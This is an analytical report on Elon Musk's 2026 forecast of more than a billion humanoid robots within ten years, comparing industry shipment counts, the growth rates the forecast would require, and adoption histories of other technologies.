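# Elon Musk's prediction of more than one billion humanoid robots within ten years

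## What did Musk predict, and on what grounds?

On 1 September 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted that the world would have more than a billion humanoid robots in ten years. He was speaking by video link to the G20 Innovation Ministerial, a two-day meeting on new technology for ministers from the Group of 20. The meeting was in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) and the dateline of the ministers' own statement, G20 (2026). *马斯克：AI或令全球经济增长20%-30%，未来十年人形机器人将达10亿台*, a Chinese report by 杨, instead places the speech at a gathering of finance ministers and central bankers in Asheville, in the same state, which looks like a mix-up.

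The Indian news agency IANS published the fullest quotations in English. Speaking of the world "10 years from now", Musk said, "I would say there are well over a billion humanoid robots." Gomez (2026), in *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*, quoted the same sentence without its opening words. Musk also said that each robot would produce five times as much as a human worker, and he asked governments to treat new technologies as legal by default.

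A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, two arms, usually a head with cameras in it, and either legs or a wheeled base. Stairs, door handles, shelves and hand tools suit the human body, so a robot of about that size and reach could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. A standard industrial robot, by contrast, is a single arm on a fixed base, and engineers arrange the production line around it.

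Tesla showed a prototype of its humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that it ran on AI that Tesla was also testing in its cars, and that employees promised hands with four fingers and a thumb, worked by a tendon-like system, to match human dexterity. Optimus is not yet on general sale. Axios' *Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would sell humanoid robots by the end of 2027. He therefore has a commercial interest in people believing the forecast, though it covers every maker's robots and would come true even if Chinese companies built nearly all of them.

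### What would make it true or false

Musk predicted how many humanoid robots there would be, so his claim is about the installed base, meaning the number in existence and in use at a given moment. Most figures about the industry are for shipments, the number that makers deliver or sell in a given period, and the two are easy to confuse. If makers ship 300 million humanoids a year and each lasts four years, the installed base levels off at 1.2 billion. If each lasts only two years, the same shipments sustain an installed base of 600 million. An announcement in 2036 that the industry had shipped its billionth humanoid would therefore not be enough to show that Musk was right, because some of those robots would already have worn out.

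On the plainest reading, the prediction is true only if more than a billion humanoid robots are in use on 1 September 2036. If 400 million were in use, it would be false, even though that world would be very strange by today's standards and most people would probably feel that Musk had anticipated something important.

Several of his terms need filling in before anyone could score the forecast.

- **"Humanoid."** Musk did not say whether a human torso on wheels counts, or a child-sized machine, or a toy. The answer could move the total a great deal, since toys are cheap to make in enormous numbers. His other remarks narrow the field: no toy does the work of five people.
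- **"There are."** A robot may exist without working. Machines in warehouses, in repair shops and in the back of a cupboard all exist, and Musk drew no line between them and robots with a job.
- **"Well over."** He gave no upper figure. In a later interview he said "at least" a billion, which is a slightly lower bar, so a billion is the fair threshold.

Existing counts already differ on which robots to include. InternetUA's *Маск прогнозує 100 млрд людиноподібних роботів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Musk's forecasts, cites an International Federation of Robotics figure of about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, which covers industrial and professional machines but not consumer or military ones. Anyone who used that rule to check the prediction in 2036 would exclude household robots, which Musk says would be a large part of the billion. Counting the robots in use will be harder still, because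 countries don't register robots as they do cars. The checker would probably have to start from shipments and guess how long the machines last.

### The argument from three growing factors

The passage on robots took up about two minutes of the speech, according to a description of the video that a forum user, SmokingJoe (2026), reposted the same day in *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots*. In that time, Musk gave only the outline of an argument.

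Musk first predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would be able to do practically any task that does not require moving physical matter. He said robots would take longer because, as the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026) paraphrased him, AI can enter the physical world only after people have built complicated supply chains and moved a great many atoms.

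Musk's main argument treated a humanoid robot's usefulness as the product of three quantities: the quality of its AI software, the power of its AI chip, and the electromechanical dexterity of its hands. He said all three are growing exponentially, meaning that each takes a constant amount of time to double. *马斯克：十年后，10亿机器人产出将超过全人类* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists the same three factors and describes one billion robots as his conservative estimate.

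The product of the three factors grows much faster than any one of them. If each factor starts at 1 today and doubles every two years, the product is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, after two years. (This rate is invented for the example; the accounts of the speech contain no rates from Musk.) After ten years each factor is 32 and the product is 32,768. The product still grows exponentially, but it doubles every eight months instead of every two years. If the factors grow at different speeds, the product still outpaces the fastest of them as long as the others are also growing.

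As arithmetic this is fine. As a description of robots it is shakier, for a couple of reasons.

One problem is that nobody has an agreed unit for the quality of software or the dexterity of a hand. Engineers can count how many operations a chip performs per second, so "the chip is getting exponentially better" has a clear meaning. But the growth curve for a hand may look quite different depending on whether it is scored by the number of different objects it can pick up or by how often it drops them. Without an agreed unit, calling the improvement exponential is an impression rather than a measurement. The factors also overlap, since better chips allow better software, so multiplying them together may count some of the same progress twice.

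The other question is whether Musk is right to multiply the factors. Multiplication correctly implies that a robot with superb software and no hands is useless, but it also lets a strong factor make up for a weak one without limit. If a robot's software became a hundred times better while its hands stayed clumsy, Musk's formula would rate it a hundred times as useful. In a kitchen, the better control would mean fewer broken plates, but nothing like a hundredfold fewer if the fingers could not feel what they were holding. For many jobs the weakest part sets the limit, so usefulness grows only as fast as the slowest factor, which is close to the opposite of what Musk concluded. The truth presumably lies somewhere between and varies by task, since wiring a house takes far more dexterity than carrying boxes.

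Even if Musk is right about how useful humanoids will become, it doesn't follow that there will be a billion of them. A 64-fold increase in usefulness does not by itself increase the number of robots. Reaching a billion also takes buyers, factories, money, and parts such as motors and gearboxes. Rising usefulness does help with the buyers, perhaps quite suddenly. A machine that can nearly do a job is worth little to an employer, while one that can barely do it may be worth a year's wages, so a smooth improvement in ability could produce a jump in orders. The three factors are therefore a reason to expect demand for a very large number of humanoids, but not to expect that industry can deliver them by 2036.

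Musk's last step does bear on the number of robots. He said that robots would begin to manufacture other robots, and that this "recursive" effect would start slowly and then expand rapidly. IANS and InternetUA both reported the idea, but neither reported a start date, a growth rate or a starting number of robots. Musk described reasons for the number to grow and then named a figure of one billion, which he does not seem to have derived from anything in the speech.

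### Ten billion, a hundred billion

Three weeks later, Musk came closer to explaining how he reached the number, in an interview on 23 September with the finance channel of CCTV, China's state broadcaster. When the interviewer reminded him of his prediction of a billion robots, he replied that it was not a hard prediction to make, that it might take less than ten years, and that ten was the latest he expected (央视财经, 2026). He did not say how likely he thought the prediction was to come true. The 90% he mentioned in the same answer was his estimate of the chance of a prosperous future, against a 10% risk that machines would replace people.

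He then predicted at least 1 billion humanoids in ten years or less, perhaps 10 billion in fifteen, and possibly 100 billion in twenty. These figures depended on the number of robots roughly doubling every year, which would increase it tenfold every three or four years. This condition was the closest he came that month to stating a growth model for humanoids. The summary on CCTV's website, 央视网's *央视财经专访马斯克，这些热点问题回应了！* (2026), omits it and gives the three totals as an unconditional forecast.

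Musk is right that a quantity that doubles every year grows tenfold in about 3.3 years, but his totals grow more slowly than that. Starting from a billion in 2036, the number of robots would pass 10 billion in early 2040 and reach about 32 billion in 2041, the year for which Musk gave 10 billion. By 2046 there would be roughly a trillion, ten times his figure. His totals imply a tenfold rise every five years, or a doubling every eighteen months. He may have been allowing for a slowdown, or simply using round numbers on television. He offered no evidence in the interview for his assumption that the number of robots will double annually for a decade or two.

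He did describe the demand he expects. He said everyone will want their own robot, something like C-3PO or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, to look after elderly parents and children and to tutor the children one to one. He also expects single individuals to run companies with hundreds or thousands of robots and software agents. A person works forty or fifty hours a week for about forty years, whereas a robot can work all 168 hours of the week and start on the day it leaves the factory. One robot for every person alive would be a little over 8 billion, close to his total for fifteen years out. The billion he predicted in the G20 speech would be about one robot for every eight people.

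The figure of a hundred billion is harder to explain in this way. In the same interview, Musk said that human wants are finite, within reason, and that there would be enough robots to satisfy them all, after which the robots might take up other work of their own accord. If so, something other than human customers would have to drive the last part of the growth, and Musk did not say what that would be.

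### Did he say that robots will outnumber people?

The headline and summary of Gomez's 18 September article for the celebrity magazine *Hola!* include the claim that robots will outnumber people. The summary puts it beside the G20 prediction, as though Musk had made both together. In their accounts of the speech, IANS, InternetUA and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, all reported the billion robots and the fivefold output, but none reported him saying that robots would outnumber people. IANS did quote him as saying that a billion robots would be "more productive than all humans combined," which could easily be misread as a claim about the number of robots.

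He has made the claim on other occasions. Fortune's *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people* (2023) reported it in March 2023. Digital Watch's *Humanoid robots and AI take centre stage as Musk joins Davos 2026* (2026) reported that he repeated it in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Switzerland, in a conversation with Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock.

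The best evidence for what Musk predicted in September is the CCTV interview, which took place five days after Gomez's article. He said there would "perhaps" be 10 billion humanoids in fifteen years, which would exceed any likely human population in 2041, though he did not use the word "outnumber". He gave the figure of a billion without a qualifier. That prediction could come true without humanoids outnumbering people, since there would still be more than eight people for every humanoid if there were a billion humanoids in 2036.

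## How many humanoid robots are there now, and who buys them?

No organisation counts the humanoid robots in use, so estimates have to start from yearly shipments and sales. Published totals for 2025 range from about 7,000 to about 35,000. Comparing them with Musk's prediction depends on which totals cover the kind of robot he meant.

### Four counts for 2025

The lowest total comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a Frankfurt-based industry body that has compiled robot statistics for three decades and has only now begun to include humanoids. It put global sales at 7,000 in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The market-research firm Omdia put shipments at about 13,000, TechNode reported. *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), from the rival firm IDC, gives an estimate of just over 18,000. The consultancy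 Frost & Sullivan estimated 35,000, according to the Chinese newspaper *China Business Journal* (2026).

| Count | Humanoids in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | about 7,000 | Full-size models above 140 cm, on legs or wheels, for industrial and professional use; no consumer or military models |
| Omdia | about 13,000 | Full-size, half-size and wheeled models |
| IDC | about 18,000 | Human-like or semi-human machines, usually with a torso, head and two arms, including small and wheeled models |
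| Frost & Sullivan | about 35,000 | Small, wheeled and pre-programmed models as well as full-size ones |

IDC's and Frost & Sullivan's counts of humanoid robots differ by 17,000, and two Chinese companies, UBTECH and Leju, account for nearly all of the difference. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reported that IDC credited UBTECH with between 400 and 1,000 humanoids and Leju with about 1,000. Frost & Sullivan credited UBTECH with 13,838 and Leju with 4,656. For AgiBot and Unitree, the top two companies in IDC's ranking, the two firms' counts differ by no more than a few hundred.

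UBTECH's extra robots must be small and very cheap. The company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), where "full-size" means taller than 160 cm, not remote-controlled and not a toy. Frost & Sullivan put UBTECH's revenue from all its humanoids at 870 million yuan. The other 12,759 robots therefore brought in about 50 million yuan, or about 4,000 yuan (less than $600) each. The same subtraction for the first half of 2026 gives about 2,000 yuan each. Both results are rough because the revenues are rounded, but a machine at that price is a toy, a classroom kit or something close to one, and Musk is very unlikely to have meant machines like these.

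Omdia's total is lower partly because its report came out at the turn of the year, when 13,000 was still a forecast. The report attributed 4,200 robots to Unitree, but CGTN (2026) reported that Unitree had announced more than 5,500. It also left only about 2,600 for all makers outside the top three combined, too few to account for the dozen or so smaller companies on IDC's list.

The IFR's figure of 7,000 needs more care, because Reuters and the IFR describe the robots differently. Nine days before the IFR published its description, Reuters reported that robots were counted if they had a human-like appearance and operated autonomously in a setting designed for people. It did not mention height. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) describes the same 7,000 as full-size machines above 140 cm, intended for uses "beyond R&D and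 entertainment". Yet Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions and companies gathering data to improve AI models had bought many of them.

Both accounts could be right if the IFR classifies robots by what the maker designed them to do and Bieller meant who bought them. A humanoid designed for factory work and sold to a university laboratory would then count. That is a guess, though a fairly natural reading of "intended". The autonomy test must also be loose, since the IFR says humanoids often need a person to control them remotely (teleoperation). The 7,000 may be too low even by the IFR's own definition, because the service-robot figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers and the IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry.

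The height rule probably explains most of the gap between the IFR and IDC. Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 robots that IDC credited to AgiBot were full-size, according to CGTN, and Unitree's best-selling humanoid, the G1, is also small. Frost & Sullivan's total of 35,000 includes about 5,000 full-size humanoids with embodied AI, which it counted separately. The firm defines embodied AI as the ability to perceive the surroundings, understand a task, plan a movement and correct it while moving, with some ability to apply skills to new tasks. Frost & Sullivan, which has the highest total, and the IFR, which has the lowest, therefore roughly agree on the number of large, capable machines but disagree about whether to count small ones.

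If small humanoids count but the cheapest do not, the best figure for 2025 is somewhere between 16,000 and 20,000. Besides IDC's estimate, three others fall in or near that range:

- Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* puts humanoids at 31% of nearly 53,000 humanoid and four-legged robots, or about 16,400.
- Counterpoint Research (2026) expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026 and calls that growth of 210%, which implies about 16,000 in 2025.
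- Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) gives production, rather than shipments, of just over 20,000.

### The first half of 2026

Makers shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, by every count that covers both periods. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 in the half-year, up 272% from a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 22,000. Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Dominate Global Humanoid Robot Revenue Ranking, Frost & Sullivan Says* (2026). That was only a thousand more than Frost & Sullivan's count for all of 2025.

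UBTECH again accounts for most of the difference between the estimates. Frost & Sullivan credited it with 16,123 robots for the half-year, and Counterpoint with about a thousand. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids, according to its interim results, reported in Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026), Frost & Sullivan's total of 36,000 includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed machines, and only 6,000 were full-size robots with embodied AI. Those 6,000 brought in $320 million of the market's $540 million in revenue, an average of about $53,000 each, compared with roughly $7,000 for the other robots.

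Chinese industry groups have published even higher numbers. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites an alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000, and 千龙网's *5家企业、3维评估、4类场景* (2026) cites another group's figure of more than 40,000. Neither article explains which robots the group counted, and both groups exist to promote the industry, so these totals deserve less weight.

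The firms disagree even about a single well-known company. AgiBot, a three-year-old Shanghai company, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the half-year according to Counterpoint, 8,400 according to Smart Analytics Global and 7,850 according to Frost & Sullivan. Sales between connected companies, which Frost & Sullivan left out of its revenue figures (*Securities Times*, 2026), may partly explain the difference. AgiBot's production supports Counterpoint's figure. The company had built 15,000 humanoids by June, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), and adding 9,700 to the 5,168 it shipped in 2025 gives 14,868.

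### Who makes them

According to Counterpoint, AgiBot had just over 43% of world shipments in the first half of 2026, and Unitree, its main rival, had 31%. Galbot, UBTECH and Leju followed with between 3% and 5% each. Smart Analytics Global also puts the two leaders' combined market share at about three-quarters. Frost & Sullivan ranks UBTECH first by both revenue and number of robots, but UBTECH leads by number only when all the cheap machines are counted.

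All five companies are Chinese. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), and Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese customers received more than 85% of the shipments in that period, up from the figure of about 75% that Interact Analysis estimated for 2025.

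American makers shipped very few humanoid robots in 2025. IDC put shipments by Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics in the tens, and Tesla was still testing Optimus internally. Frost & Sullivan found that Tesla and Figure mostly use their robots themselves. Robots kept for a company's own use are part of the installed base but not of sales, so all of these counts miss them. The omission was probably small in 2025, but it could matter a great deal later if Tesla makes large numbers of robots for its own factories.

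### Who buys them, and for what

In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoid shipments went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research, according to Counterpoint. About 19% went to service and guidance, such as greeting customers or working in an unmanned pharmacy, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics.

The entertainment buyers include Chinese rental companies, which hire out AgiBot's small X2 for shows and events. Universities and laboratories buy humanoids to study them. Other companies and training centres buy robots to produce data. They have people guide a robot through a task such as folding a shirt, perhaps several hundred times, and record the movements so that an AI model can learn from them.

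Smart Analytics Global reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of first-half shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. The two firms counted similar numbers of robots from the same leading makers, so the difference must lie mostly in how they classify the robots. A company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer, and a manufacturer that buys fifty humanoids to collect training data is an industrial one, but Counterpoint would put both purchases in its 60%. However, Smart Analytics Global contrasts industrial and commercial customers with Unitree's performance and research business, so it can't be counting every dancing robot as commercial. Data collection would then have to account for much of the difference.

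Counterpoint's picture is more believable because the other counts resemble it. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of humanoids in 2025. Interact Analysis estimated that only about 10% of that year's production went into real-world applications. Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, called most of the robots "performative rather than functional". According to Frost & Sullivan, customers bought just 700 humanoids for production work in 2025 and 1,200 in the first half of 2026. The 1,200 were 3% of the firm's total for that half-year, although they would be a fifth of the full-size machines if all were full-size.

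Factories are buying humanoids, but in small batches. Bieller told Reuters that carmakers, who were among the first to try humanoids, usually have fewer than ten on trial and sometimes a few dozen. Counterpoint reports larger groups of AgiBot's wheeled G2 on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Counterpoint's percentages imply about 4,000 humanoids for factories and warehouses in six months, more than three times Frost & Sullivan's figure, so the two firms must distinguish trials from jobs differently even in this category.

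Many of these buyers have reasons other than getting the work done cheaply. Interact Analysis found that most real-world projects at the end of 2025 were small trials that depended on government subsidies, strategic investments or a supply relationship between the buyer and the robot maker. For example, a company that hopes to sell motors to a robot maker has a reason to buy a few of its robots. Such sales can grow quickly for a year or two without showing that humanoids earn back their price, and demand created by subsidies can disappear when the subsidies end.

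### The whole of 2026

Estimates for all of 2026 range from 50,000 to 90,000. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 and Smart Analytics Global nearly 60,000, while Reuters reports that Bank of America expects 90,000. Morgan Stanley expects 50,000 in China alone, excluding prototypes, trials and robots that makers keep for themselves. It forecast 14,000 in January, then 28,000, and raised its forecast to 50,000 in June, according to an article published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Forecasts for 2026 have been too low so far, which is a point in Musk's favour.

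To meet Counterpoint's forecast of 50,000, makers would have to ship about 28,000 robots in the second half of the year, modestly more than in the first. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 would require 68,000, or three times the first half's shipments, if the bank counts robots as Counterpoint does. AgiBot's output does not suggest a jump that large. The company had built 20,000 robots in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), so it built around 5,000 in the three months or so after June, close to its pace earlier in the year. On Frost & Sullivan's wide definition, however, 90,000 looks quite reachable, because makers sold 36,000 in the first half and would need to sell only 54,000 in the second.

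Announced orders are a poor guide to how many humanoid robots there are now. 千龙网 reported that UBTECH had taken more than 13,000 orders for a home companion robot but expected to deliver only 1,500 to 2,000 of them by the end of the year.

### An estimate of the installed base

Humanoids shipped before 2025 add little to the number in use at the end of 2026. IDC's growth rate of 508% implies shipments of about 3,000 in 2024, and Interact Analysis put that year's production below 2,000. Nobody has published a retirement rate, so the table below assumes that a third of the robots shipped before 2026 are broken, worn out or permanently in storage in the low case, a fifth in the middle case and a tenth in the high case.

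| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped in 2024 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Shipped in 2025 | 13,000 | 18,000 | 35,000 |
| Shipped in 2026 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| No longer in use | −5,000 | −4,000 | −4,000 |
| **In use at the end of 2026** | **60,000** | **77,000** | **124,000** |

The installed base is therefore roughly 60,000 to 125,000, and about 80,000 is a reasonable single estimate. As a rough check, if AgiBot's 20,000 robots were about 42% of all humanoids ever made, in line with its recent market share, the world had built about 48,000 by September. Adding about 14,000 for the last quarter, half of what Counterpoint's forecast implies for the second half of the year, would bring the total to 62,000, which is closer to the low case than the middle one. The high case depends on Frost & Sullivan's definition, which includes cheap small robots.

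For comparison, about 5 million industrial robots work in factories worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Consumers bought 34.2 million service robots in 2025, mostly simple household machines.

A stricter definition makes the starting point much smaller. Frost & Sullivan puts sales of full-size humanoids with embodied AI at 5,000 in 2025 and 6,000 in the first half of 2026, which suggests a total of about 20,000 by the end of the year if sales keep rising. The closest thing today to the robots Musk described are humanoids bought for production work, and Frost & Sullivan's figures for those add up to 1,900 by the end of June 2026.

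## How fast would the number have to grow?

The number of humanoid robots in use would have to double about every nine months to reach one billion in 2036. This assumes a starting point of 100,000 at the end of 2026. The actual number will probably be about 80,000, but rounding up simplifies the calculation and slightly favors Musk's prediction.

Going from 100,000 to 1 billion is a 10,000-fold increase. Thirteen doublings multiply a number by 8,192, so a 10,000-fold increase takes slightly more than that, about 13.3. Ten years divided by 13.3 is nine months. The yearly growth factor is the tenth root of 10,000, or 2.51, so each year has to end with two and a half times as many robots as it began with. (Musk's deadline is strictly 1 September 2036, four months before the ten years in this calculation run out. Holding him to the day would shorten the doubling time to 8.7 months.)

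| End of year | In use, growing 2.51-fold a year | Added that year | In use, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 | | 100,000 |
| 2027 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| 2028 | 630,000 | 380,000 | 400,000 |
| 2029 | 1.6 million | 950,000 | 800,000 |
| 2030 | 4 million | 2.4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2031 | 10 million | 6 million | 3.2 million |
| 2032 | 25 million | 15 million | 6.4 million |
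| 2033 | 63 million | 38 million | 13 million |
| 2034 | 158 million | 95 million | 26 million |
| 2035 | 398 million | 240 million | 51 million |
| 2036 | 1 billion | 602 million | 102 million |

At the halfway point, the end of 2031, there would be only 10 million humanoids, 1% of the total Musk predicted, so he could look badly wrong even if he were exactly on course. It would be just as easy to conclude too early that he was right, because a few years of growth at this pace would involve modest numbers of robots and would not test whether industry can make hundreds of millions.

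About 600 million of the billion humanoids would have to arrive in the final year, 2036. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* puts electric car sales in 2025 at just over 20 million, a quarter of all new cars. That makes about 80 million new cars in total, so the world would have to add more than seven humanoids in 2036 for every new car sold in 2025.

### Other starting points, and robots that wear out

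The required growth rate depends less on the starting number than one might expect. The table below starts from 20,000, roughly the number of full-size humanoids with embodied AI likely to exist at the end of 2026, and from one million, which is far above any current count.

| In use at the end of 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Growth per year | Added in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
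| 20,000 | 15.6 | 7.7 months | 2.95-fold | 660 million |
| 50,000 | 14.3 | 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 630 million |
| 100,000 | 13.3 | 9 months | 2.5-fold | 600 million |
| 1 million | 10 | 12 months | 2-fold | 500 million |

Starting with ten times as many robots reduces the number of doublings needed by only 3.3. Market-research firms disagree about whether to count small humanoids, but this changes the required doubling time by just a month or two, and growth would have to be fast under any plausible count.

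These figures assume that robots never wear out. On the path from 100,000, makers would have to produce about 620 million robots in the final year if each were scrapped after four years, 640 million if after three, and 715 million if after two. The increase is small because, after a decade of growth at this pace, 84% of the robots in use would be less than two years old.

Scrapping would matter much more once growth slowed, since a billion robots that each lasted four years would need 250 million replacements a year.

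### Does doubling every year get there?

Musk mentioned only one growth rate that month, a rough doubling every year, and it would not produce a billion humanoids by 2036. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so 100,000 robots would become about 102 million, a tenth of his figure. At that rate, the number would pass a billion in the spring of 2040.

That is not quite a contradiction. In the 央视财经 interview, Musk mentioned the doubling only after repeating his prediction of a billion, as a condition for his larger totals, so it most naturally describes growth after the first billion. On that reading, he gave no growth rate for the period his prediction covers.

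If he did mean the whole period, he was using "roughly" very loosely. Growing 2.5 times a year instead of doubling would make the final number nearly ten times as large after ten years.

Faster growth at the start would also reconcile the two. If the number of robots quadrupled every year until the spring of 2030 and then doubled every year, it would still reach a billion at the end of 2036. Nearly 10 million humanoids would have to be in use by spring 2030, compared with about 2 million on the steady path. This makes 2030 a useful date for checking the prediction.

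Musk seems to expect most of the acceleration to come early. EconoTimes reported that he told Forbes in May 2026 that there would be at least 100 million humanoids in five years, and perhaps a billion. Even if the deadline is the end of 2031, reaching 100 million would require the number to quadruple every year for five years. After that, growth of only 58% a year would be enough to reach a billion by the end of 2036, with about 370 million robots added in the last year instead of 600 million. His two forecasts are consistent, but the May forecast requires much faster growth over the next few years than the September one.

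### Growth so far

To reach a billion robots at a steady rate, humanoid shipments would need to grow about 2.5-fold a year, and they are currently growing faster than that. Counterpoint Research found that they nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reported that IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the half-year, more than five times the figure a year earlier.

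DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, reports in *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped from July to September, which brought its total for the first nine months of 2026 to over 38,000. Makers need to ship only about 12,000 more in the last quarter to meet Counterpoint's forecast for the year, and they will probably beat it.

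Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, and the third quarter was roughly 45% higher. The midpoints of those two periods are four and a half months apart. At that rate, shipments would multiply by about 2.7 in a year, barely above the required pace. This is a rough estimate, since the totals are rounded and sales may vary with the season. Still, growth may already have slowed a good deal from the fourfold rate in the year to mid-2026.

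High growth rates are also easy to achieve from a small base. By Counterpoint's count, shipments in the first half of 2026 were only about 16,500 higher than a year earlier. A few companies can add that many by opening production lines. On the steady path, shipments would rise by more than 360 million between 2035 and 2036.

Reaching a billion would also require new kinds of customers. Entertainers, laboratories and data collectors buy most humanoids today, but together they want far fewer than a billion. DIGITIMES reported that growth is now shifting towards service uses, mainly in shops, theme parks and public places. That market is broader but still tiny compared with factories and homes.

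The present growth rate can't last. Quadrupling every year from 100,000 would produce about 100 billion humanoids by the end of 2036, a hundred times Musk's prediction and more than twelve for every person alive. Everyone, including Musk, therefore expects growth to slow, but they disagree about when.

### The S-curve

New products usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new buyers. Plotted against time, the number in use forms a shape like a stretched letter S. The usual mathematical description is logistic growth, which *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) explains with two quantities: an initial growth rate, *r*, and a ceiling, *K*. If *N* is the number in use, then

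rate of increase of *N* = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

While *N* is tiny compared with *K*, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and growth is exponential. When *N* reaches half of *K*, the bracket is one half, so the percentage growth rate has halved. The number of users added per unit of time also peaks at this point. As *N* approaches *K*, the bracket falls towards zero and growth stops.

Steady exponential growth to a billion is therefore a simplification. On a logistic curve, according to the same paper, the ratio *N*/(*K* − *N*) grows exponentially throughout, so one can calculate the growth Musk's prediction would require for any assumed ceiling *K*. If the world would eventually want 2 billion humanoids, their number would have to grow 2.7-fold a year at first, and about 460 million would be added in the last year. With a ceiling of 1.25 billion, the number would have to grow nearly threefold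 a year at first. Yearly additions would then peak at about 330 million in 2035 and fall to 280 million in 2036.

In these examples, a slowdown near the end would cut the largest yearly increase by up to half, but growth over the next few years would have to be faster. The slowdown would also leave the industry with factories it no longer needed for growth, and investors might foresee this. If the ceiling is below a billion, the prediction fails at any growth rate.

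Nobody can estimate the ceiling from today's figures. Suppose there are 100,000 humanoids and the ceiling is 1 million, because the robots never get beyond shows, laboratories and a few factories. The bracket in the formula is then 0.9, so growth has slowed by only a tenth. If the ceiling is 10 billion, growth has barely slowed. Detecting that difference would require shipment counts accurate to a few per cent, but the counts for 2025 differ by a factor of five.

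*Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of road transport and climate policy, points out that when one technology replaces another, researchers need data from beyond the midpoint of the adoption curve to work out how long the change will take, and by then the forecast is much less useful. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) similarly says of technology in general that fitted curves are most uncertain at the start, when people most want a forecast.

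One finding favours Musk. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, reports that programs fitting logistic curves tend to make them level off as early and as low as the data allow, especially when the data are noisy. It advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. A sceptic who fitted a logistic curve to humanoid shipments to predict that the market would level off at a few million would be using a method that tends to set the ceiling too low. The history of other products is better evidence because their growth did not depend on anyone's choice of curve.

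### How fast other products grew

The table below compares the steady path with six earlier cases. Each row starts at the approximate date when the product reached about 100,000 units. The measures differ, with some rows showing items in use, one showing total production and one showing yearly sales.

| Product | About 100,000 | Later level | Time taken | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
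| Smartphones in use | about 1997 | 1 billion in 2012 | about 15 years | 13–14 months |
| Electric cars in use | about 2012 | 80 million in 2025 | 13 years | 16 months |
| US wartime aircraft, total built | spring 1943 | 300,000 in 1945 | just over 2 years | about 17 months |
| Household robots sold per year | about 2003 | 34.2 million in 2025 | about 22 years | 2.6 years |
| Solar panels installed | late 1970s | 1 billion in the mid-2010s | nearly 40 years | about 3 years |
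| Cars in use | about 1905 | 1 billion around 2010 | about a century | about 8 years |
| **Humanoids in use, on the steady path** | **2026** | **1 billion in 2036** | **10 years** | **9 months** |

Smartphones came closest to growing this fast. Strategy Analytics, a market-research firm, considered Nokia's Communicator, introduced in 1996, the first modern smartphone, and estimated that more than a billion smartphones were in use by the third quarter of 2012. Reaching the first 100,000 presumably took a year or so. From then on, the number roughly doubled every year, the pace in Musk's later remark, and took about five years longer to reach a billion than he allows for humanoids.

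The later stages are even less encouraging. Smartphone sales grew fastest in 2010, by 73%, according to another market-research firm, Gartner (2016). The steady path needs 151% growth every year, even when makers are already shipping tens or hundreds of millions of robots. Smartphone makers took about five years to raise annual shipments from roughly 120 million to 700 million. Humanoid makers would have two years to make a similar jump, from 95 million to 600 million.

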